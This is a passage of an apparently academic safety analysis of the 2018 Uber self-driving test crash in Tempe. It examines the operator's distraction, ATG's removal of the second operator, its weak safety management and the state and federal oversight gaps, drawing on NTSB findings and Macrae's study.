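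The operator started the stream at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached public roads, so the monotony of that night's drive cannot have led her to do it. If complacency was responsible, she had become complacent on earlier trips. The NTSB calls the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction, and then calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, without separating the two. Green replies that no one could watch the same road with full attention for 73 circuits. He is surely right, but setting up a phone in advance is different from a lapse in attention. Complacency can explain why she felt safe enough to stream, but it does not follow that every operator would do the same.

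A test programme that relies on operators has to plan for both deliberate phone use and passive inattention, so the difference between them matters less to its design than it might seem. Rules and dismissals may deter some phone use, but they do nothing about an operator who keeps her phone in her bag and stares through the windscreen without taking anything in.

### From two operators to one

When the operator started her training, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group put two people in every test car. The pilot sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was ready to take over. The co-pilot, or event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. The co-pilot also called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base.

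In September and October 2017, ATG merged the jobs of tagging events and watching the road. It told the NTSB that its new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both, and that using one operator per car let it put more cars on the road. The operator in the Tempe crash had started as an event tagger and began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

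ATG's first reason was partly sound. The NTSB agreed that the tablet made the work less complex, but found that the remaining operator still had more to do than before, including occasionally looking away from the road to touch the screen. In May 2018, Lina Karam, an engineering professor at Arizona State University, saw a contradiction in relying on an attentive operator while requiring her to monitor data (KJZZ, 2018). Her objection applies to the job in general, but tagging played no part in the last seconds before this crash, since the operator had entered nothing for 19 minutes.

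The more serious loss was the second person's presence. In the NTSB's view, the co-pilot could have spotted a hazard and also reminded the pilot what the job was. Neither function appears in the job description of someone hired to annotate events, which may be why ATG considered a simpler tablet an adequate replacement. In Leveson's terms, the co-pilot had also been an informal control, but ATG compared only the formal duties. An operator would find it much harder to stream a show for forty minutes beside a colleague whom the company encouraged to report such behavior.

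The NTSB found that removing the second operator reduced the safety redundancies in the tests and increased the demands on the remaining operator. This is a finding about risk, since nobody can show that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. That person would have had a laptop to look at, and would have needed to shout early enough for the operator at the wheel to react.

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, offered a harsher explanation in a concurring statement. He thought ATG dropped the observer because everything was going so well, and he called that automation complacency too, suggesting that managers can become complacent about a machine just as operators do. This is his interpretation. ATG's stated reasons were the tablet and the number of cars.

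### Video that supervisors rarely reviewed

ATG could monitor its operators through an inward-facing camera in every test car. The company said that managers spot-checked the recordings at random, but it also told the NTSB that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of this operator before the crash, and her supervisor did not mention reviewing any.

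The company kept records only of checks that found a violation. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber could not supply logs of when phone checks had taken place. Without the total number of checks, ATG could not calculate a rate from the 18 violations or tell whether phone use was common or rare.

Enforcement was also uneven. ATG classed phone use at the wheel as a critical infraction, which was supposed to result in dismissal, but it dismissed nine of the 18 operators and gave the other nine remedial training.

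ATG encouraged operators to report each other, and managers mostly looked at video after someone had done so. Removing the second operator therefore probably weakened the video checks too, because the colleague best placed to see and report phone use was no longer in the car. The NTSB comes close to this conclusion when it says that removing the second operator made the effects of poor oversight worse. The inference that fewer witnesses meant fewer checks applies CAST's kind of reasoning to the NTSB's facts.

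Supervisors could have watched more video without much extra effort. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, about one for every 16, and each shift already ended with a debriefing of 10 to 15 minutes. Almost any few minutes of video recorded while the vehicle was moving on the crash trip would have shown the operator looking down repeatedly. Whether the same was true of earlier trips is unknown, because the glance analysis in the NTSB's final report covers only the crash trip.

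### Operators after the crash

ATG's internal review after the crash recommended finding better ways to keep operators vigilant and changing how the company measured their performance. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people, now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat only watches the road and takes over when necessary, while the one in the passenger seat does the tagging and acts as a second monitor.

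After the crash, Uber also limited operators to 4 hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2. Previously they could drive for up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after at most 4.5. New training of at least 30 hours covered distraction, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two specialists.

A new camera system monitors the operator's attention in real time. If the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. This closes two feedback loops, one to the operator within seconds and one to the company soon afterwards.

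The chime alone might not have been enough in Tempe. The NTSB does not give the exact threshold, but the operator's last glance began 6 seconds before impact, so a chime after 3 seconds would have left her 3 seconds to stop the car. Full braking had to begin about 1.2 seconds before impact, so she would have had 1.8 seconds to look up, understand and brake, less time than she had needed to answer the earlier alert. A chime after 5 seconds would have come too late, with only 1 second left. The reports to supervisors would probably have done more, because with a 3-second threshold her glances would have triggered at least seven reports in the three minutes before the crash, and many more over the months if she regularly looked away like this.

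The NTSB was suitably cautious in concluding only that the second operator and the live monitoring begin to address the weaknesses in oversight. A camera can show where an operator is looking but not whether she is taking anything in, and ATG's operators passed the same spots far more often on the short Pittsburgh loop than in Tempe. ATG was also improving the software, which by the NTSB's own account of complacency makes the operator's job harder.

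## How Uber managed the risks of testing

ATG's managers decided how many people sat in each test car, what the operators had to do and whether testing continued. They were the people most directly responsible for meeting one of the four safety constraints that follow from the crash, which was to find out when a safeguard was not working and to change or stop the tests until it worked. They had the authority to do this, as ATG showed when it stopped all testing on public roads the day after Herzberg died.

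An analyst using CAST would ask who at ATG was responsible for that constraint, what the managers believed about the risk, and what information reached them. The NTSB documented the responsibilities and some of the information that reached managers. It recorded much less about what individual managers thought, and most of what is publicly known about that comes from journalists.

### Who was responsible for safety

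ATG was about three years old at the time of the crash and employed more than 1,000 people. According to the NTSB, it had no corporate safety division and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The same person therefore had to keep the tests running and judge when they were too dangerous to run, which in Leveson's terms combined the goal of the tests and the constraints on them in one job.

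The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that ATG had a technical System Safety team and that Uber had a separate safety team for its ride-hailing business. The gap in ATG's safety work was in operations, meaning the operators, their shifts, their supervision and the roads they drove on.

ATG also had no formal safety plan and no document stating which departments had to assess which risks. It used Uber's general list of corporate "norms" as its guide, which the NTSB reproduces from a stock-exchange filing. The eight norms include "We do the right thing. Period." and one that begins "We make bold bets." None mentions safety or would help a manager choose between adding a safeguard and keeping to a schedule.

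### Rules and their enforcement

ATG had safety rules for operators, including a fairly clear rule on phones. Drivers could not use a hand-held phone, but they could use a mounted, hands-free device for official tasks such as navigation. The company went over the rule with the operator in June 2017, during her first week of training. The rule was part of a larger booklet, and ATG had no record that she had signed or received it separately, but she had signed a form agreeing to all the driver policies.

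The NTSB criticises the missing signature because transport companies typically issue such policies separately. Its absence probably made little difference here, since the operator knew the rule. A bigger weakness was that ATG described the penalty in two ways. Under the phone policy, a violation "could" lead to discipline up to and including dismissal. Under the company's three-level scheme of infractions, any physical use of a phone while operating a test car was critical and meant dismissal. ATG dismissed only half of the 18 operators it caught, and a manager could have justified either decision under the rules.

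Drug testing was worse. ATG's policy called for tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident, but the NTSB found that practice differed from site to site. No employee who started after May 2017 had taken a pre-employment test, and the operator started that June. She never took a drug test for ATG, including after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene and could have asked for one. A police expert who examined her there found no grounds for testing, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

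ATG had no fatigue policy. Its only communication about fatigue was an email on 7 February 2018 reminding the operators' supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

### Known limitations of the software

The NTSB faulted ATG for failing to manage a limitation it could have anticipated, rather than for having imperfect software. The software had difficulty with people crossing midblock. The board argued that the danger of such a limitation depends on the other safeguards around it.

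ATG switched off City Safety and removed the second operator. It also restricted the software's braking, on the assumption that an operator would step in. Each decision was easier to defend if the other safeguards were still in place, so a risk assessment had to look at them together.

Reviewing the removal of each safeguard separately can understate the combined risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has three independent safeguards and that each misses one dangerous situation in ten. Together they miss one in a thousand. Without one of them the car misses one in a hundred, and without two it misses one in ten. A manager who reviews the two removals separately, each time assuming that the other two safeguards remain, will estimate one in a hundred both times and overlook the actual rate of one in ten. Real safeguards are seldom independent, and nobody knows ATG's actual numbers. But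 combining the effects of separate decisions is typically a safety manager's job, and ATG had no dedicated safety manager.

The strategy depended on an attentive operator taking over in time, an assumption ATG could have checked at any point by watching its own video. The 18 phone violations were evidence against it, but managers apparently treated them as individual misconduct rather than as a sign that the safeguard was weak. This view of the managers' thinking is an inference from ATG's response, which was to dismiss and retrain operators while cutting the number of people in each car.

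### Safety culture and safety management systems

The NTSB summed up these weaknesses as an inadequate safety culture. It defines safety culture as the individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organisation approaches safety management. A safety management system (SMS) is more concrete. It is a formal, organisation-wide set of procedures for managing risk and checking that the controls work. The board used the four components that the US aviation regulator recommends and found ATG weak in each:

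| Component of an SMS | Purpose | ATG before the crash, according to the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets methods, processes and organisational structure | No corporate safety plan; some policies applied only sporadically |
| Safety risk management | Determines when risks need new or different controls | Too few backup safeguards for the software's limitations |
| Safety assurance | Keeps checking whether controls work and looks for new risks | Cameras in every car, but little review of the video |
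| Safety promotion | Spreads safety practice through training and communication | Policies not individually acknowledged; supervisors applied some of them inconsistently |

Safety assurance is essentially what Leveson calls feedback, so the table and a CAST analysis show the same gap. A company with an SMS can still make bad decisions, because it can hold every meeting and fill in every form while believing something false about its operators. A CAST analysis therefore also covers what managers believed.

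Blaming a safety culture can be circular if an investigator infers a poor culture from failures and then cites that culture to explain them. The NTSB supports its verdict mainly with evidence about policies, staff and enforcement, which are easier to observe than values and attitudes. Its evidence on drug testing helps avoid the circularity because the lapse in testing played no part in the crash. The lapse is independent evidence that ATG did not reliably enforce its own rules.

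### The 37 earlier crashes and incidents

Managers did regularly receive one kind of feedback, reports of collisions. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that ATG recorded in autonomous mode before Tempe, another vehicle struck the test car, mostly from behind and otherwise along the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised the test car while it was stopped.

The test car was the striking vehicle in the remaining two crashes. In one, it hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane into its path. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and hit a parked car while steering away.

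In most of the crashes on this list, other drivers hit Uber's vehicles. But the bollard crash deserved more attention than its share of the list suggests. The bollard was partly in the lane and neither the software nor the operator avoided it, and the same two safeguards failed in Tempe.

The list could not show that the tests were unlikely to kill anyone, because road deaths are rare even among bad drivers. Sumwalt told the Senate that 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, or nearly 90 million miles per death. ATG's cars had covered the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Even if the tests had been a hundred times as deadly per mile as ordinary driving, the cars would have had a slightly better than even chance of covering that distance without a death. The company had also driven other routes, but its total mileage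 was still far too low to settle the question.

Managers would have learned more from near misses, because they happen much more often than deaths. When an operator took over from the ADS, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one of them labelled "Critical" for potentially hazardous situations. ATG was therefore collecting data that could have given much better warning than a list of collisions. The most detailed evidence on whether anyone had time to study the data comes from the press.

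### Macrae's study

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, combined this press evidence with the official record. He wanted to know what makes autonomous systems risky once people and organisations are taken into account. His study, which did not use CAST, drew on 48 public documents about the crash: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports.

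Macrae analysed the documents by constant comparison, a method from qualitative social research. The researcher labels everything relevant in each document, then compares the labels and merges them into fewer concepts until these account for all the material. Macrae then compared his concepts with existing theories of accidents and grouped the concepts into five domains, whose initials form the framework's name, SOTEC. The last column of the table summarises the sources he cites for each domain.

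| Domain | Where the risk comes from | How it applies to ATG | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way parts of a system depend on each other | Misclassification led to wrong predictions and then to no braking; new software reached public roads with few checks | NTSB, Uber's safety reviews |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and formal rules | No SMS, no dedicated safety staff for operations, little monitoring of operators, little regulation | NTSB, external review |
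| Technological | The capabilities and limits of the machine | An immature ADS that lost objects' histories, held back its brakes and had no independent backup | NTSB, with press reports on immaturity |
| Epistemic | Gaps in what the organisation knows and learns | Slow review of near misses, little use of simulation, limited sharing of safety data | Mostly press |
| Cultural | Shared values, habits and assumptions | A focus on mileage, fear for the unit's survival, discouragement of dissent, faith in human vigilance | Mostly press |

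Within these domains Macrae distinguishes 24 patterns, with names such as "learning lag" and "concern quashing". He acknowledges that they overlap. The one-second delay before braking, for instance, appears in four of them, so they are not 24 separate failures. They work better as a checklist for a company that is still testing than as a measure of how badly ATG did.

Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one case and on partly contested press reporting. He also coded the documents with existing accident theories in mind, and the article doesn't mention a second researcher checking the coding, so another analyst could have drawn the boundaries between domains differently. The uneven evidence matters more for a control analysis. The NTSB establishes fairly well what ATG did and lacked, but the explanations of why its managers acted as they did come largely from the epistemic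 and cultural domains, where the evidence is weakest.

### Information, communication and coordination

The fourth step of CAST looks for factors that affect the whole control structure, such as how an organization handles information about its own tests. According to press reports that Macrae cites, the ADS in ATG's test cars disengaged every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. One test car had driven on a pavement and another had nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane. Reportedly, nobody reviewed either event for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them.

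This manager argued that ATG had more cars on the road than it could learn from, and a few days before the crash gave the advice "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". Macrae draws from this the general principle that a company should test no faster than it can analyse the results. The warning is probably the most valuable evidence in the press coverage, because the manager gave it before anyone knew the outcome. Hindsight still affects which warnings reporters publish, and a large company may receive many warnings that are not followed by an accident.

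Press reports also said that a test vehicle was damaged almost every other day in the month before the crash, or about 15 times. The NTSB's figure is much lower, at 37 events over a year and a half, or about two a month. Both may be right, because the board counted only events in autonomous mode, while the press figure may include scrapes under manual control or minor damage that nobody classed as an incident. If so, managers would have learned of more damage from the repair shop than from the list of 37.

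Upward communication also seems to have been poor. ATG encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues, but an operator who admitted to using a phone at the wheel could be fired. Macrae notes that the external review Uber commissioned after the crash found no channel for raising safety concerns without risk of punishment. Press reports also describe staff who had no authority to halt testing, and some who were afraid to speak up. The NTSB's list of changes ATG made after the crash lends these reports some support, because it includes a new system through which any employee could report a concern and request a halt.

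The clearest failure of coordination concerns people crossing midblock. The NTSB documents that the trainers prepared for them but the software's goals left them out. The software's designers may not have known what the trainers knew about jaywalkers, or they may have known and put the problem off. Either explanation is plausible, given press accounts of several teams testing different parts of the car with limited coordination.

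### Change over time and commercial pressure

ATG reduced its safeguards in the year before the crash. According to the NTSB, nobody who joined after May 2017 took a pre-employment drug test, and by the end of October ATG had moved to one operator per car. Macrae, citing press reports, adds that the company removed the software's emergency braking in November 2017 and at some point disbanded a small team of drivers who tested the cars in especially difficult situations. For months nothing went badly wrong, which could easily have looked like evidence that the changes were safe.

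Almost everything known about the commercial pressure on ATG comes from journalists. Macrae cites reports that ATG aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Uber's previous chief executive said in 2016 that if the company was not among the first to have self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". His successor was reportedly considering closing ATG, and its leaders wanted to impress him on a test ride. Managers also cared a great deal about how many miles the cars drove themselves. Reporters linked this to the use of a single operator per car and to pressure on drivers to keep going.

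The company's own statements support parts of this account. ATG told the NTSB that using one operator let it put more cars on the road. As Macrae points out, Uber conceded in its 2018 safety report that counting miles could create "perverse incentives". Neither statement proves that managers knowingly traded safety for mileage. More miles also meant more data, and managers could sincerely have believed that more data would make the car safer.

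The link between passenger comfort and braking is more doubtful. In November 2017 ATG reportedly introduced a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it removed emergency braking. ATG said it did so because of the risk of false alarms. The timing suggests that comfort played a part, but unnecessary sudden braking is both unpleasant and unsafe, so ATG may have had both motives. The board also records that ATG stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same month. If the target was real, it was meant for a future service or a demonstration, and people on the road in Tempe were exposed to a design tuned for future riders.

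The NTSB's findings do not mention commercial pressure. An analyst using CAST would have asked managers directly about deadlines and budgets, and would have wanted to see the emails and presentations that reporters obtained. Without that evidence, commercial pressure remains a plausible explanation for the timing of ATG's decisions, supported more by insiders' accounts than by public documents.

### What changed after the crash

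During the nine months it kept its cars off public roads, ATG reviewed itself and commissioned the external review, led by a former head of the NTSB. The outside reviewers recommended that ATG develop an SMS with expert help and appoint senior managers for operational safety and for operator training. They also called for periodic, unannounced checks on operators.

ATG created a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management and hired a specialist from aviation to run operational safety. It moved the operational safety and training teams out of the operations department, so that the people judging the tests no longer answered to those running them. This removed the conflict of interest in the old head of operations' job. ATG also wrote a fatigue policy, had each operator sign the phone and disciplinary rules, and gave the NTSB records showing that it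 now carried out its drug tests.

The new concern-reporting system was an improvement, but employees could only request a suspension of testing, not order one. How well it worked would have depended on how managers answered the first few requests.

The board thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit of all ATG's reforms, but they were also the slowest. In May 2019, about five months after it resumed testing on public roads, ATG told investigators that it would need four to five years to put its SMS fully in place. The NTSB judged that the plan "begins to address" the deficiencies and issued recommendation H-19-52, which asked ATG to complete an SMS with at least the four standard components.

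ATG kept presenting its reforms in public. FreightWaves' *Revisiting Uber crash reveals safety standards for AV testing still lacking* reports that, at an industry symposium, ATG described a safety overhaul that went beyond engineering to "the risk of the entire enterprise we are putting on the road". *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that in August 2020 ATG promised to publish more safety information in an update to the voluntary self-assessment it had first filed with NHTSA in November 2018. These statements are evidence of what ATG planned and wanted people to know, but not of whether supervisors were watching the video.

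In December 2020, before anyone could see ATG's finished SMS, Uber announced that it was selling the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary page on its automated-vehicle investigations, notes the change of ownership and lists recommendation H-19-52 as closed on 26 April 2024, but does not give the grounds. The board closes recommendations for several reasons, including that they no longer apply, so the closure does not prove that anyone completed ATG's SMS.

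The board addressed recommendation H-19-52 only to ATG. The day after the board adopted it, Sumwalt told senators that the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests.

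## Oversight by Arizona and the federal government

Arizona had the power to stop ATG's tests, and on 26 March 2018 Governor Doug Ducey told the state's transport department to suspend them. ATG had taken its cars off public roads a week earlier. Before the crash, the state's rules gave officials no way to learn that anything was wrong.

In CAST, a government is a controller like any other, so the analyst asks what it required, what information it received and what it could stop. Neither Stanton nor the NTSB puts the questions this way, but the NTSB's record contains most of the answers for both Arizona and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

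### How the tests came to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber started testing in San Francisco without the permit that California required. It argued that the permit rule applied only to cars that could drive with nobody monitoring them, and that its own cars needed constant human monitoring. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed, and Uber took the cars to Arizona with Ducey's encouragement. The monitoring that Uber cited to avoid the permit failed in Tempe fifteen months later.

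Ducey had set the rules for such tests in an August 2015 executive order. According to the NTSB, the order allowed automated cars on the road with or without a person inside. For the driving system, it required only that someone, in the car or elsewhere, direct the car if necessary. Companies did not have to submit an application.

A second order followed on 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash. Companies testing cars with nobody inside now had to send the transport department a written statement confirming that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe state after a failure, and met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the department had no process for checking it. Companies testing with a person in the car only had to obey existing law, so ATG did not send a statement.

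These rules make sense if officials believed that a person in the driver's seat made a test car about as safe as an ordinary one, but this is an inference from the orders, since the NTSB does not report what officials thought. If they did believe this, they had no feedback that could have corrected them, because the state did not ask how many operators a car carried or whether anyone checked on them.

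Stanton's diagram states that there were no regulations for testing automated vehicles and no SAE standards for it, but the NTSB's record shows that Arizona had limited rules and that SAE had published guidelines in March 2015 for testing prototypes on public roads. The guidelines covered operator training and oversight, route selection and a gradual move to more complex roads. ATG was not required to follow them, and Arizona did not make them a condition of testing.

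### States that reviewed applications

The NTSB compared Arizona with California and Pennsylvania. The table shows the rules for tests with an operator in the car.

| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania (from July 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | None | Compulsory | Voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one |
| Operator | No special conditions | Special training; must control the car or actively monitor it | Training plan; measures against fatigue and inattention; above 25 mph, a second operator or enhanced training |
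| Earlier testing | No requirement | In controlled conditions | In simulation and on a closed course |
| Information for the state | None | Crash reports; yearly count of disengagements | Risk mitigation plan or federal self-assessment |
| Review | None | The DMV can ask for more before it approves | The state can ask for more, and did so with all six |

Pennsylvania did not have the guidance shown in its column when ATG was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. Members of the task force that wrote the guidance told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. The rule on second operators therefore reflects what officials learned from Tempe and is not evidence that a reviewer in 2017 would have thought of it.

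The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules make testing safer, and it did not present either Arizona or California as a model. It also reported a criticism of California's disengagement counts. A company can lower its count by setting its software to hand over control less readily, which may make the car more dangerous, while a cautious company whose system disengages at the first sign of trouble will look worse because its count is higher.

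### The federal approach in 2018

In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers and the operation of vehicles. A self-driving car supervised by an employee does not fit clearly into this division because, as the NTSB observed, it may not be obvious whether the computer or the human controls the car. In Leveson's terms, this is a coordination problem, since the state and federal governments could each assume that the other was covering the risk.

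The Volvo XC90 met all federal standards for new vehicles, and it still met them after ATG added its equipment. Switching off City Safety did not violate them either, because none required collision warning or automatic braking. NHTSA could also act on safety defects, but it had neither set standards nor proposed tests for automated driving systems.

NHTSA's guidance at the time of the crash, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (September 2017), listed 12 areas of safety, including how a system detects and responds to objects, how it falls back after a failure and how it interacts with people. NHTSA encouraged companies to publish a safety self-assessment covering these areas, but did not require the reports, approve them or publish evaluations of them. It encouraged companies only "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the driver's engagement, the safeguard that mattered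 most in Tempe.

ATG filed its first self-assessment with NHTSA in November 2018, eight months after the crash. When the NTSB finished its report, 16 companies had filed one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Even if all 16 held California permits, about three-quarters of the permit holders had not filed.

### What a permit review would have found

Whether a review would have changed anything depends on when it took place and what the reviewers asked. Two of ATG's decisions are useful for testing whether it would have.

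Because ATG was testing at up to 45 mph, Pennsylvania's later rule would have required it to justify using one operator per car. ATG might still have kept the single operator, since the rule accepts enhanced training in place of a second operator and ATG could have offered its existing three-week course. California's conditions, as the NTSB lists them, call for only one operator.

An initial review would also have missed the removal of the second operator. ATG made that change well after it began testing in Arizona, so the review would have approved a plan with two people in each car. When Uber obtained a Californian permit in March 2017, for example, its cars still carried two operators. To catch the change, a state would have had to review the plan regularly or require companies to report changes to their safeguards.

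ATG's safety measures could also have reassured a reviewer on paper, since it had a camera in every car, banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. ATG is unlikely to have disclosed in a written plan that supervisors rarely watched the video, but a reviewer would have learned this by requesting the log of checks.

Rules in other states would probably not have exposed the braking design. California's conditions cover operators, earlier testing and reports, and none would have required a company to disclose action suppression. Pennsylvania asks what happens when the ADS disengages, but in Tempe the ADS stayed engaged. A company could truthfully have written that its operators take over in emergencies, and many reviewers would have accepted that.

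Expert review could have exposed the design, but an engineer would have needed to ask what the car does by itself when a collision is imminent. A truthful answer would have described action suppression and the rule against hard braking, and anyone who also knew that City Safety was off would have seen how much depended on the operator. A form without that question would probably not have revealed this.

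### The five recommendations to governments

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations on 11 December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days. Five of the six concerned oversight, and in the sixth the NTSB asked ATG to finish its safety management system.

The board addressed recommendations H-19-47 and H-19-48 to NHTSA. It reasoned that the self-assessments varied so much in detail and subject because they were voluntary, the guidance was cursory and nobody evaluated them. Mandatory reports would set a uniform minimum, and NHTSA's evaluation would give the states an expert opinion to rely on. In H-19-48, the board asked for "ongoing evaluation". This could have caught ATG's change to a single operator if companies had been required to keep their reports up to date.

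The board addressed recommendations H-19-49 and H-19-50 to Arizona, whose rules had not changed since the crash. It pointed out that any other company could still test there as ATG had. Under H-19-49, companies would have to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators and measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe. The board wrote these requirements knowing what had gone wrong, so they are close to the two questions that should have been asked about ATG's tests. H-19-50 adds a group of experts to judge the applications, because a form alone would repeat the weakness of Arizona's existing system, which accepted written statements without checking them.

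Recommendation H-19-51 went to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. The association's May 2018 guidelines advised states to set up a committee on these vehicles, but did not advise them to require companies to submit a safety plan for approval.

| Recommendation | Addressee | Request | Latest known status |
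|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make self-assessments compulsory for companies testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate them continually, including how companies monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a risk management plan | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
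| H-19-51 | Association of state administrators | Tell states about the crash and encourage both steps | Closed in December 2020, acceptable action |

The detailed classifications come from an NTSB (2023) letter on automated trucks. The NTSB's summary page gives closing dates for H-19-51 and the recommendation to ATG, but not for the other four. A June 2026 copy of NHTSA's list of open recommendations still includes both recommendations addressed to that agency.

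### NHTSA's refusal and the case for light regulation

NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, within the deadline. It shared the board's concern about testing on public roads, but said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information in a self-assessment "from a safety perspective". Until one existed, it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest way to advance transparency and safety, and it promised to revisit the recommendations when understanding had improved. It asked the board to classify its response as acceptable, but the board had classified it as unacceptable by the time it submitted its *2020 Comments to NHTSA AV Test Initiative RFC*.

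NHTSA could decline the NTSB's recommendations because, as the Eno Center for Transportation notes, the law requires the Department of Transportation to answer them in writing but not to carry them out. The center adds that many refusals are about cost, because federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation, while the NTSB doesn't have to do so for a recommendation.

NHTSA's argument about the lack of consensus is partly persuasive, and the NTSB itself acknowledged that a standard measure of a system's perception would be difficult to devise. But the NTSB answered that testing needs a different kind of judgement from approving a finished product. Without a score for path prediction, an official can still ask who is watching the road, who checks on that person and what will brake the car if both fail. The lack of consensus is also a better reason for rejecting H-19-48,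 which would require evaluation of companies' reports, than for rejecting H-19-47, which would only require companies to submit them. NHTSA could still object that compulsory reports would create false confidence if nobody evaluated them.

Another argument for light regulation is that rules can keep designs from changing. Federal standards include examples, since they were written for cars with human drivers. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. The argument applies much less to requiring each company to write and defend its own plan. Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, also argued that regulations can change as the technology does.

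Companies can also move their tests to another state, as Uber did, but California's permits did not drive the industry away. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) lists California with Arizona, Georgia and Texas as the states where a few cities have services that need little or no involvement from a driver. Uber's move is still a good argument for a federal minimum, which a company cannot escape by changing states.

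Voluntary rules can work when a company gets something in return, as in Pennsylvania, where officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval. NHTSA's self-assessment gave companies no such approval, because NHTSA did not judge the reports. At the NTSB's board meeting, Jennifer Homendy, a board member who had spent 14 years writing laws, said there was "a big difference between the words 'should,' 'encourage to' and 'shall'", according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

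### Oversight since the crash

As far as the record shows, Arizona has not adopted the board's recommendations. Ducey's spokesman said in 2019 that the state would review them, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. In 2021 the legislature wrote the governor's approach into law with House Bill 2813. The law requires a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police for cars that run with nobody inside, but it did not create the expert review the board had recommended. Two years later the board was still awaiting a response, which suggests the state had never given it a substantive answer.

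NHTSA first expanded voluntary disclosure through its 2020 AV TEST initiative, under which companies could publish information such as the number of their test vehicles, the streets they used and photographs of the cars. The board objected that the initiative required no specific information, and in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* it again asked NHTSA to require that safety-critical information be available and evaluated.

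The main change came in June 2021, when NHTSA issued a standing general order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The agency kept the order in 2025 but reduced the reporting duties. The order gave NHTSA feedback it had lacked in 2018, but only after a collision. Had the order applied to ATG before the Tempe crash, NHTSA would have received something like the company's own list of 37 crashes and incidents. It would have learned about the bent bollard, but not about the phone violations, the near misses or the missing second operator.

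In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for vehicles with automated driving systems. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), wanted changes that would encourage "robust participation" and limit unintended consequences for the industry. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, objected that the proposal left out many of the NTSB's recommendations, and called for mandatory standards and rigorous oversight before any endorsement.

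In 2026 the federal government has proposed loosening some rules for automated vehicles while developing others. Besides the brake pedal proposal, NHTSA wants to drop the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in cars driven only by software, which its administrator calls an unnecessary burden in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. The administration is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such requirements could cover a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, but not necessarily how a company supervises its operators. There are still no federal risk management requirements for testing on public roads, according to the NTSB's overview page, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*.

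Later recommendations depend on H-19-48, which remains open. In 2020 the board asked NHTSA to consider, when it examines self-assessments, how automated vehicles behave around school buses, and NHTSA lists that request as open too. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* records that on 12 January 2026 a vehicle operated by Waymo, a driverless-car company, passed a school bus that was loading pupils in Austin, Texas. Eleven days later another Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock near a school in Santa Monica, California. Both investigations were still open in April 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether a review would have helped. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that the board's recommendations are valuable even when nobody acts on them, because they document what the industry should be doing.

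## Other accident analysis methods applied to the same crash

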